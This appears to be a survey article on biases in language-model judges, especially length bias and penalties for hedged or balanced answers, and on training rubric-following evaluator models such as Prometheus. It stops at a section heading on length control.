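# Training open evaluator models on scoring rubrics to reduce length and decisiveness bias

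## Language-model judges, scoring rubrics and the two biases

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text, usually other models' answers to users. Developers use them because people ask chatbots open-ended questions whose right answers no program can look up, and because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched humans' more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. Judges now rank models on leaderboards, and in training they often supply the reward that a model learns to increase.

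Judges can also prefer an answer because it is longer or sounds more confident, even when neither makes it better. One proposed defence is to train a model, with weights that anyone can download, to score answers by whatever written rubric it receives. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) built the best-known model of this kind, Prometheus, and described it in a paper of the same name. Whether the defence works depends partly on how one defines bias.

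### How a judge grades

In direct assessment, the judge receives a question, one answer and marking instructions, and returns a score, usually from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it receives the question with two answers and returns the better one, or a tie. Zheng and colleagues describe the drawbacks of both methods. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Direct assessment scales easily, but a single score can miss a small difference between two good answers, and scores tend to change with the judge model. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, add that a judge has trouble scoring objectively without a reference answer, a sample that would earn the top score. Pairwise comparison is also prone to position bias, in which a judge may favour whichever answer comes first (or, less often, second).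 The cautious remedy is to compare the answers once in each order and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

Many researchers still recommended pairwise comparison. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested that advice by having ten language models judge 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions in four different ways. It then compared the resulting rankings with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous replies. For every judge except GPT-4o, asking for a number from 0 to 100, or for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", produced rankings closer to the human one than asking the judge to compare each answer with GPT-4's. But these rankings compare whole systems, and errors on single answers can cancel out over 500 of them, so the result does not show that direct assessment grades any one answer more accurately.

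The judge can be one of three kinds of model. The easiest to set up is a general model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, prompted to grade without further training. The user can change the grading standard by editing the prompt. Kim and colleagues objected to depending on a vendor's model because the vendor can update it at will, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. They also objected to the cost, estimating in 2023 that having GPT-4 score four models, in four sizes each, on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000.

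An evaluator model is a language model trained further on examples of judging. It still reads and writes text, so it can take a rubric as input and give reasons along with its score. If its weights are open, a user can keep using the same version indefinitely.

A scalar reward model, by contrast, maps a question and an answer straight to one number, with no written reasons. Its developers train it on human preferences between answers. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, gets a pairwise verdict from such a model by having it score the two answers separately and taking the higher-scoring answer as its choice. The number means little on its own because the scale varies between models. Among the reward models that Gera and colleagues ran, some kept their scores within a range as narrow as −0.1 to 0.4, while others spread them from −3,000 to 5,000. The usual input also has no place for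 a rubric, so the model applies whatever standard it learned in training.

### What a rubric contains

Each scoring rubric that Kim and colleagues use has a criterion and a description of what earns each score. (Other rubrics are checklists.) In one of theirs, the criterion is that a non-expert in the subject can understand the answer. That rubric, slightly reworded, is below.

| Score | What earns it |
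|---|---|
| 1 | Jargon and complex language fill the answer, and a non-expert cannot follow it |
| 2 | The answer explains some things but still leans heavily on jargon |
| 3 | The answer is fairly clear, but a non-expert could still struggle with it |
| 4 | A non-expert can follow most of it; only a few terms or ideas are complex |
| 5 | A non-expert can follow all of it, with no jargon in the way |

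This rubric was paired with a request to explain photosynthesis to a middle-school student. The answer being graded used the term "biochemical reaction", gave the chemical formulas for water and glucose, and mentioned chlorophyll and chloroplasts with little explanation. GPT-4 and Prometheus both gave it a 3 and criticized the technical terms. The reference answer instead compares plants to little chefs who need ingredients.

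Prometheus receives the question, the answer, the reference answer and the rubric in one prompt. It is instructed to write feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general", and then to give a whole number from 1 to 5. None of the rubric's five score descriptions mentions length or confidence. If someone doubled the length of the photosynthesis answer with more sentences in the same vocabulary, or opened it with "without any doubt", its score should stay at 3, but testing is needed to find out whether a judge would keep it there.

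### Bias and error

For their test set JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, wrote a judge's verdict J as a function of three things. In short form:

J = f(Q, Z, C)

Q is how well the answer does the task set by the instruction. Z is the features of the answer that have no bearing on the task, such as its tone or unnecessary words. C is the context of the judgment, such as a note in the prompt that 90% of people prefer the second answer. When the judge compares two answers, each has its own Q and Z. An ideal judge's verdicts would depend only on Q. A judge is biased when changes in Z or C systematically change its verdicts while Q stays the same.

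Plain error is a failure to read Q. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two answers to the square root of 36, one saying 6 and the other saying 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that picks the second has failed at arithmetic, and tone and length may not have influenced its choice.

Researchers differ on which failures of a judge count as biases and which as errors. Ye and colleagues included "fallacy oversight" among their twelve biases, meaning that the judge attends to the final result and overlooks a faulty step in the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later classified it as an error. A faulty step makes an answer worse at its task, so a judge that overlooks it has misjudged Q. The older classification has some merit, since such a judge goes wrong in a predictable way, but making the judge indifferent to length and tone would not fix the problem.

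A single verdict cannot show whether bias or error produced it. Ye and colleagues therefore change one irrelevant feature of an answer and ask the judge to evaluate it again. If the verdict changes, something other than Q affected it. But this test also counts a judge as stable if it picks the wrong answer both before and after the edit, so Zhou and colleagues look only at verdicts that were right before the edit.

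It is hard to change Z without also changing Q. Ye and colleagues use another language model to rewrite answers. They want edits that preserve an answer's correctness and as much of its meaning as possible, but are still large enough to expose a bias. These rewrites can change Q by accident. Added sentences tend to bring added facts, and changing "may cause" to "causes" makes a stronger claim, which may be false.

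A rubric changes the meaning of Q in the formula. Zhou and colleagues define Q relative to the instruction alone. Once the judge has a rubric, Q becomes the degree to which the answer meets the rubric, and whatever the rubric leaves out falls under Z. That can include qualities that matter, such as accuracy, as well as irrelevant ones. Under a strict reading of the photosynthesis rubric, a very simple explanation would earn a 5 even if it were false.

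### Length bias and decisiveness bias

Length bias is a preference for a longer answer when the added length does not make it better. Many researchers, including Zheng and colleagues, call it verbosity bias. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and a longer one mentions a "detailed examination of the decimal values" before wrongly concluding that 0.11 is greater. A judge with a length bias prefers the longer, incorrect answer.

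A judge has a length bias only if it rewards words that could be deleted without making the answer worse on the criterion being scored. A correlation between length and score does not prove this bias, because long answers often contain more useful information, which a fair judge should reward.

Decisiveness bias is a preference for confident or committed wording that does not make the answer better. It has two forms, and a test for one can miss the other.

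Researchers usually test decisiveness bias as a preference for confident wording. Zhou and colleagues call this assertiveness bias, a tendency to favour strongly confident answers over hedged ones. Their example contrasts the plain statement "0.9 is greater than 0.11" with the confident but false "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9". Confidence, like length, is sometimes relevant to quality, since a hedge makes an answer more accurate when the evidence is mixed but misleads when the matter is settled. The bias is the preference for the confident version that remains when the claims in both versions are equally well founded.

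The other form concerns questions that call for several sides. Some judges may mark an answer down for presenting those sides, as if it were indecisive. This can be called a "balance penalty". It differs from a dislike of hedging, because an answer can present two sides in firm language, and a one-sided answer can say "perhaps" in every sentence. An experiment that swaps "perhaps" for "undoubtedly" therefore measures the preference for confident wording, not the balance penalty.

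The term "decision bias" looks like decisiveness bias but means something else. Kim and colleagues use it for a judge's habit of giving some scores more often than others. Gera and colleagues saw the same habit in judges that could choose any number from 0 to 100 but kept returning to a few values, which left many answers tied. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In one set of graded material, the reference labels put 36.3% of items at levels 4 and 5, but none of five judges put more than 4.2% there. Generous labels could explain part of the gap. Decision bias is a property of a judge's scores as a whole, whatever the answers look like, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 would have an extreme decision bias but no length or decisiveness bias.

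Gera and colleagues use the second term, "decisiveness", for a judge's tendency to exaggerate a real gap between systems, not for how confident the answers sound. Where humans prefer the stronger of two systems in about 80% of comparisons, it tended to win more than 90% with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge. Gera and colleagues could not determine why. Differences in taste among humans may make the systems look closer than they are, or the judges may recognise strong systems by some shortcut. Nor do they treat decisiveness as a clear fault. A wider gap means that fewer answers are needed to tell which system is better, and the more decisive judges in their study ranked the systems somewhat more accurately (a correlation of 0.55).

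### Four answers to a policy question

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot, "Should our city cap rent increases?", and that four replies come back.

- **A, short and one-sided:** "Yes. A cap keeps tenants in their homes when rents jump, and the city should pass one."
- **B, padded and one-sided:** A's point, after an opening on how much housing matters to everyone, then the same point in other words, then a summary of it.
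- **C, short and balanced:** "A cap protects people who already rent from sudden increases. It can also lead owners to sell up or build less, which hurts people still looking for a home. The choice turns on which group the city most wants to help."
- **D, padded and balanced:** C's content with B's kind of padding.

Without a rubric, nobody can say for certain which verdicts are biased, because the user may have wanted either a recommendation or a survey of the arguments. A judge that marks C down may have guessed that the user wanted a recommendation. One rubric might give its top score to an answer that gives the best reason on each side and explains what the choice depends on, and its bottom score to an answer that argues one side as if no other existed. Under that rubric, C and D deserve the same high score, and A and B deserve the same low score. A different rubric, written for someone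 preparing a debate speech, might reward the strongest case for the cap, and A and B would then score highest.

| The judge scores | Under the rubric for a fair account of both sides | Under the rubric for the strongest case in favour |
|---|---|---|
| D above C | Length bias | Length bias |
| B above A | Length bias | Length bias |
| C above A | Correct | Error, or a bias towards balance |
| A above C | Balance penalty, unless the judge has misread C | Correct |
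| B above C | Balance penalty, length bias or both | Correct, though length may have helped |

Ranking A above C is a bias under one rubric and correct under the other, even though the answers are the same. The rubric also determines how a judge should treat length. If it rewards brevity, the judge should penalize padding. Without such a line, a judge that scores D below C for its padding also departs from the rubric, in the opposite direction from length bias. Testing for a bias toward confident wording would require a fifth reply, such as A with "Undoubtedly" in place of "Yes", which should score the same as A under either rubric.

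The example also shows how the two biases can hide each other. C is longer than A because it covers both sides. A judge with both a length bias and a balance penalty would raise C's score for its length and lower it for its balance, so the judge's scores for the pair might look fair. Comparing B and C under the rubric for both sides is more revealing because the worse answer is also the longer one, but a wrong verdict could still come from either bias.

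All this assumes that a rubric has one clear meaning, but real rubrics can be ambiguous. One criterion in Kim and colleagues' tests was whether the answer gave "a balanced view of the factors". The question was why someone might prefer a small local shop to a large chain store even at higher prices, and Vicuna 13B gave six reasons, all in favour of the local shop. GPT-4 scored the answer 4 out of 5. Its feedback praised the equal weight given to the six reasons but noted that the answer left out the advantages of chain stores, which the reference answer had included. Prometheus also gave a 4 and made a similar point about chain stores, and the human annotators called its feedback overly critical. "Balanced" could mean treating the requested reasons evenly or being fair to the other side, and under the second meaning, six reasons for one side hardly deserve a 4.

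## How large the two biases are in judges without special training

Testing whether rubric training reduces a bias requires knowing how large the bias is in a general model that has only been prompted to grade. Length bias varies greatly between models. Two of the three judges in a 2023 test favored crudely padded answers almost every time, while all five of the newest judges in an October 2026 study marked padded answers down. The main finding on confidence is that judges penalize hedging, which is not quite the same as rewarding confident words.

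### Early tests of length bias

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three judges with a "repetitive list" attack. They picked 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased items before the original ones, so a list of five became a list of ten. Each judge compared the longer version with the original and failed if it preferred the longer one.

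Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they were not just guessing between similar answers. The sample is small, though. A list that states every point twice is also easy to spot, so GPT-4 might have done worse on better-hidden padding.

Ye and colleagues ran a larger test with CALM, the set of bias tests they built in 2024. It has 500 maths and science questions, each with two answers by GPT-4-Turbo. Both reach the right result, but one is less clear and coherent. A language model lengthened the worse answer with redundant sentences, and the judge compared the pair again. Across six judges, the share of verdicts that stayed the same (the robustness rate) ranged from 0.884 for Qwen2-72B to 0.977 for GPT-4o.

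Ye and colleagues also sent the unchanged prompts twice, because randomness in the models' output can change a verdict even when the prompt stays the same. GPT-4o repeated 99.8% of its verdicts and Qwen2 99.4%. Subtracting the robustness rate from these figures leaves about 2 changed verdicts in 100 for GPT-4o and 11 in 100 for Qwen2 that randomness does not explain.

The order of the answers in CALM could make a judge look less biased than it is. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reused CALM's data and found that the better answer always comes first. A judge that favours the first answer will therefore stick with the better one because of its position. GPT-3.5 Turbo strongly favours the first answer. When Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order, padding changed 16 in 100 of its verdicts beyond chance, compared with about 10 in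 the original run. Other settings also differed between the two runs, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

CALM also pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding will still choose the better answer and get a perfect score. Ye and colleagues noticed that some judges favored very wordy answers less while others favored them more, but the robustness rate does not distinguish between the two.

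### A taste for length or a taste for completeness

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built two sets of answer pairs to separate length bias from a preference for more complete answers, and ran five general models on them between April and June 2025.

The padding set has 50 pairs, each with a short answer, 64 words on average, and an expanded version of about 178 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions under instructions to elaborate without adding facts. The right verdict is a tie, although a judge that penalizes filler could reasonably prefer the short version. Soumik scores a judge by the share of pairs in which it prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores +1, and one that always calls a tie scores 0.

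The truncation set has 25 pairs. In each, Soumik paired a thorough answer of about 485 words with a copy cut off at a sentence boundary after roughly 40% of its length. The longer answer is more complete and should win. In both sets, the longer text is a little under three times the length of the shorter one, so a judge that only counted words would choose the longer answer every time. A judge that assessed only content would choose the longer answer in the truncation set but not in the padding set. One that could not distinguish a complete answer from a fragment would do no better than chance on the truncated pairs.

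| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in padded pairs | Share of truncated pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

The truncated pairs matter most for the last two judges. On the padded pairs alone, GPT-4o's score near zero could mean that it ignores filler or that it cannot tell the answers apart. Its 0.96 on the truncated pairs rules out the second explanation. Llama and the two Gemini models may well recognise completeness too, but their high scores on the truncated pairs are weaker evidence of this, because they also reward filler and a preference for longer answers would produce the same scores.

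The scores for individual judges are imprecise. With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 comes from a difference of six verdicts. A judge that decided every pair by coin toss would score at least that far from zero about half the time. It would score at least as far from zero as Gemini Flash about one time in eight, and as far as Gemini Pro less than one time in a hundred. The evidence for length bias in Llama and Gemini Pro is therefore fairly strong, but Claude's apparent preference for short answers could easily be chance.

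Soumik says that the expansion was sometimes shorter than the answer it was supposed to expand, and links this to 16 of the 50 pairs, though the description of these pairs contradicts itself. The scores are based on actual length, so if the original was the longer text in those pairs, up to a third of the set does not test padding. Also, one model wrote all the filler, so judges might react differently to padding written by people.

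Soumik found that formatting distorted the judges' decisions more than length did. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Outside such controlled pairs, long answers often have more formatting than short ones, so some apparent length bias may be a preference for formatting.

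### Prompts that raised agreement but not fairness about length

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including using a plain prompt, asking twice with the answers swapped, asking for step-by-step reasoning, taking a vote across several runs or several models, showing a reference answer, and supplying a rubric. The main measure was how often the judge's verdict matched a human label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions published by Zheng and colleagues.

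The most successful method combined three of these by having the judge score each answer on a rubric, reason step by step, and repeat the process with the answers in the opposite order. Agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash, and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, but barely changed for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Only the gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

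The rubric alone did much less. Its five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) are each scored from 1 to 5. Adding the rubric to the plain prompt changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, too little for a test of this size to distinguish from chance. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, the rubric changed four judges' results by at most two points and lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 58.5%.

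A judge can agree with people more often and still favour long answers, so none of this shows that length bias fell. The combined method raised the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
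| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Claude's agreement with humans increased the most, and its slight preference for short answers became a slight preference for long ones. One possible reason is that the human labels also favour longer answers, so a judge with the same preference could match them better. Soumik suggests instead that a more elaborate prompt makes the longer answer seem more thorough. The choice of criteria could contribute to that, since a padded answer can look more complete and more deeply reasoned than it is.

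However, the rubric can't fully explain the rise, because step-by-step reasoning without a rubric took GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26, nearly as far as the combined method did. Soumik gives no length score for the rubric alone, so its share of the rise is unknown. No strategy reduced the preference for length in all five judges. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a rubric alone will remove length bias, though the rubric was generic and none of the judges had been trained to follow rubrics.

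### Recent judges that mark padding down

Lukassen and colleagues fixed both weaknesses of CALM's length test. They put the better answer first in only half of the pairs, and they made two versions of each pair, one with the worse answer padded and one with the better answer padded. The second version can detect a judge that dislikes long answers, because such a judge will switch to the worse answer when the better one is padded.

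They tested seven language-model judges, two from CALM's original line-up and five from 2026. The figures below are the changes, in percentage points, in how often each judge chose an answer after it was padded. A plus sign means the judge chose the answer more often with padding.

| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
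| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo has the classic length bias and rewards padding on both the better and the worse answer. GPT-4o hardly reacts, which fits its score near zero in Soumik's test. All five judges from 2026 penalize padding. Padding the worse answer seems to have almost no effect on them, but that is because they had already picked the better answer in 94% to 98% of the original pairs, so the worse answer had few verdicts to lose. From CALM's design alone, one would have concluded that these judges had no problem with length.

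Lukassen and colleagues call a reaction a bias only if the judge clearly changes more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond what it changes by chance. All five 2026 judges meet that standard when the better answer is padded, changing 10 to 19 verdicts in 100, even though every judge's prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence its evaluation.

It is debatable whether marking down padded answers is a bias. The two answers in each pair differ mainly in clarity, and padding makes a clear answer less clear. One question asks for the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a $2 magazine. The original answer takes three sentences. The padded version adds remarks such as "interestingly enough" and ends with "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1." A reader could fairly find the padded version worse than the original, and perhaps no better than the other answer in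 the pair. However, the prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as criteria, but not conciseness, so under a strict reading the judges should have kept their verdicts.

The same example shows a flaw in this way of testing length. The padding added the phrase "firmly concluded", which is confident wording, so a judge that changes its verdict may be reacting to the extra words, their tone or both. The prompt that produced the padding asked for an unchanged style of expression, but evidently models do not always follow this instruction.

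The table may show that developers trained length bias out of their models and then overcorrected, but some of the contrast between the studies could come from the task. Soumik's judges from 2025, three of which clearly or probably favored longer answers, worked from a minimal prompt and compared an answer with a padded version of itself. The 2026 judges received an explicit warning about length and compared two different answers. The contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 judges is firmer, since they all received the same prompts.

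A defence against length bias should aim for a score of zero rather than a lower one, because a method that only pushes a judge towards short answers would reduce the bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo but worsen it in GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Decision models compared with their base model

Lukassen and colleagues mainly set out to compare ordinary judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer, such as "A is better" and "B is better", and write no text. At the median, using a 2026 language model as the judge costs 37 times as much as using a decision model. Most of the eight decision models in the study are language models that their developers trained further to make decisions, so their results give an early indication of how specialised training can affect a judge's biases.

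The eight decision models reacted to padding less than the 2026 language models did. When the better answer was padded, the typical decision model chose it 4 percentage points less often, compared with 12 points less often for the typical language model. Three of the eight (Jev, Kev 4B and D1) still met the standard for a bias. Clef Flash was the only one that clearly rewarded padding on either answer.

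Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as an ordinary judge. Padding the better answer changed 10 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 2 in 100 for Perplexity Decider and 6 in 100 for Clef. But a note in the prompt claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed only 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for the two models built on it.

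Lukassen and colleagues cannot say what caused either change. The decision models were trained differently from Qwen, but they also receive a differently structured request and write no explanation before deciding. The comparison is still a reason to test a judge trained against one bias for other biases too.

### Correcting for length after the judging

Another approach is to adjust the judge's results without changing the judge. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The ordinary win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, so if the judge favors long answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more.

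The correction uses a regression, a statistical fit of the judge's verdicts to several factors at once. In simplified form:

log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer = strength of the model + effect of the length difference + effect of the question

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of winning and its probability of losing. The correction fits the equation to all the verdicts, sets the length effect to zero, and averages the predicted chance of winning across the questions. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. For instance, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons might have a corrected win rate of 52% after the advantage of its longer answers is removed. If the judge is biased against long answers, the fitted length effect is negative and the correction raises a wordy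 model's win rate.

This takes little extra work because it needs no new verdicts, and it works for any judge whose bias is reasonably regular. But it estimates the length effect from ordinary answers, so it can also remove credit that a model earned with more useful content. Soumik's padded and truncated pairs avoid this problem because they change one thing at a time, but nobody can build such pairs for every comparison on a leaderboard.

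The correction also adjusts a win rate over many questions and does not change individual verdicts, so it does not help someone who uses a judge to grade one essay or to reward one answer during training. A judge that follows its rubric would be more useful in these cases because it would get the individual score right.

### Hedged and confident wording

CALM has no test for confident wording. Its closest test is for emotional tone, in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrites answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Emotional tone affects judges far more than padding does. In Lukassen and colleagues' runs, the 2026 judges chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often once it had an emotional tone. One angry rewrite opens forcefully with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", so judges do not reward every assertive tone. But the test does not measure how judges treat a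 calm answer that sounds more or less sure of itself.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test set for measuring whether expressions of certainty or doubt affect LLM judges' verdicts. It uses the 20 phrases that language models most often use to express certainty ("strengtheners", such as "very confidently") and the 20 they most often use to express doubt ("weakeners", such as "I'm not sure"). GPT-4o added these phrases to existing answers, and human annotators checked that the results read naturally and that no answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

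EMBER has two parts. In the first, which has 2,000 items, a judge sees a factual question, a reference answer and one model's answer, and must say whether the model's answer is correct. In the second, which has 823 items, the judge sees one correct and one incorrect response to an instruction and must pick the correct one. Every pair comes in nine versions, since each response can be plain, strengthened or weakened. The judge sees each version in both orders.

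The table gives the percentage of right verdicts. The first three columns cover GPT-4's correct answers to the factual questions. In the last three, the incorrect response is always worded plainly and only the wording of the correct one changes.

| Judge | Single answer, plain | Single, strengthened | Single, weakened | Pair, plain | Pair, correct one strengthened | Pair, correct one weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
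| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 |

Hedging usually hurts an answer's evaluation far more than emphasis does. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of the plain correct answers but fewer than half of the hedged ones. When comparing pairs, every judge was less likely to pick the correct response if it was hedged. GPT-4-turbo is a partial exception, because it was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers when it judged answers one at a time.

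Emphasis did not help either. In both parts of the test, answers with a strengthener such as "undoubtedly" did the same as the plain version or slightly worse. The judges still preferred these emphatic answers to hedged ones. If other judges behave the same way, comparing plain answers with emphatic ones will show little bias or even a reversed one, while comparing emphatic answers with hedged ones will show a large bias that comes mostly from the hedge.

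Hedging also made the judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B marked only 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers as wrong when they were stated plainly, but 87.2% when they were hedged. The model was rejecting hedged answers whether or not they were correct, so the higher figure does not mean it had become better at detecting mistakes.

GPT-4o lost 19 percentage points on single hedged answers but only 5 in the pairs. The paper concludes that robustness depends on the task. One plausible reason is that in a pair the rival response is plainly wrong, so hedging the right one seldom changes the verdict. A judge scoring a single answer has nothing to compare it with, and may also read a phrase like "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a refusal to answer. For rubric-following evaluators, the larger drop is more worrying because they mostly score one answer at a time. The drop was smaller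 on correct answers from a second system, Newbing, where GPT-4o fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

Human annotators did not show the judges' bias against hedged answers. Nine annotators marked answers to 100 of the factual questions, with three annotators for each version of the wording. They were right 87.3% of the time on both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0% of the time on weakened ones. This supports treating the judges' behaviour as a bias rather than a reasonable response to the wording. But the annotators had the reference answer and only had to check whether each answer matched it. People reading an essay or medical advice without an answer key might well rate it lower for hedging, and sometimes they would be right to.

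### When neither answer is clearly better

Exactly one response in each EMBER pair is correct, so a good judge can ignore the wording and choose by correctness. In real comparisons, it is often less clear which response is better, and hedging seems to matter more.

The same paper includes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which Llama-3-70B compared outputs from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both, one or neither of the outputs could be correct. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's output 58.6% of the time with plain wording, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added weakeners to it. This drop of almost 36 points compares with 16.5 points for the same judge in the pairs with one correct response. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of questions differ and the paper does not break the result down by how many of the outputs were correct. Still, the larger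 drop is what one would expect if judges rely on tone when correctness does not decide between the outputs.

A fall of that size would reverse a ranking. It would also discourage developers from training models to acknowledge uncertainty, as some now do, because a leaderboard that relied on such a judge would rank those models below worse models that never express doubt. The researchers tried several prompting methods, and some reduced the bias, but none removed it.

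All five judges in EMBER date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models were generally less affected than smaller ones, so newer judges may do better. The results on length show that a baseline bias can change substantially within two years and even reverse direction. The EMBER results therefore don't establish whether a judge from 2026 penalizes hedging as much as Llama-3-8B did, or at all.

### The balance penalty

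None of these experiments measures the balance penalty. The factual questions in EMBER have one right answer, and so do the maths and science questions that CALM uses to test padding. Soumik's padded answers take the same position as the short ones. A judge could pass all of these tests and still mark an answer down for setting out both sides of a policy question.

Testing whether a judge is neutral between opposed stances would not be enough either. Suppose a judge compares an answer in favour of a cap on rents with an equally good answer against it. A neutral judge will call a tie or choose each side about equally often, but it could still rank both answers above one that weighs the two sides, which is a pure balance penalty. Another judge could lean heavily towards rent caps and still give the balanced answer full marks whenever the rubric asks for balance.

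A judge's political lean can look like a penalty for balance. A judge that favours rent caps may rank the answer supporting them first, the balanced answer second and the answer opposing them last. Comparing only the first two would suggest that the judge penalises balance. A direct test therefore needs one-sided answers from both directions. If the balanced answer scores below both under a rubric that calls for a fair account, a lean towards one side cannot be the cause.

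Such a test would also have to use answers of about the same length, written in equally firm language. People who set out both sides of a question tend to write phrases like "it can also lead to" and "this may hurt", which resemble the phrases that judges penalized heavily in EMBER. They also tend to write more, which could help their answers with a judge like Llama 3.3-70B. A fair comparison would also give each answer the same number of reasons. The balanced answer might have two reasons for the cap and two against, while each one-sided answer had four for its own side.

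## How an open evaluator model is trained on rubrics

Prometheus learned to grade from 100,000 examples, nearly all written by GPT-4. Its developers kept good and bad answers to roughly the same length so the model could not infer the score from length. They describe no similar precaution for confident or balanced wording. Several later evaluators reuse this data and differ mainly in training method.

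### Building the Feedback Collection

Kim and colleagues call their dataset the Feedback Collection. Earlier datasets mostly contained grades for general qualities such as helpfulness. Training on one fixed standard does little to teach a model to use a rubric, so they wanted many different standards. They built the dataset in four steps.

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. It saw four of the handwritten rubrics at a time, chosen at random, and invented a new one. It also paraphrased the new rubrics, so that the evaluator would learn to handle the same criterion in different words.
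3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, making 20,000, and a reference answer for each instruction. The instructions had to suit the rubric, since asking whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss makes no sense for a maths problem.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, along with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 graded answers.

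For each example, GPT-4 was prompted to write an answer that deserved a particular score, such as 2, and that score became the label. This avoids a separate round of grading and yields as many bad answers as good ones, but an answer can turn out better or worse than intended. Kim and colleagues made a test set in the same way, and when GPT-4 graded those answers, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.74 with the intended ones (1 would be a perfect correlation). Randomness in GPT-4's grading explains some of the gap, but answers that didn't deserve their intended scores probably explain some of it too.

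Each example has the four inputs Prometheus receives in use, followed by the feedback and score it should produce. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the technical report on a later evaluator, reprints an example from the collection. That example is summarised below, with feedback that Selene Mini's developers generated themselves.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A novelist wants help with a funny author's note for a comic mystery |
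| Answer to grade | Five flat sentences, which mention "a light-hearted anecdote" without telling it |
| Rubric | Whether the answer uses humour or wit well, from 1 (none at all) to 5 (perfectly integrated) |
| Reference answer | A playful note that ends with a joke about garden gnomes |
| Feedback | The answer has no humour and leaves out the anecdotes that the note needs |
| Score | 1 |

### The control for length

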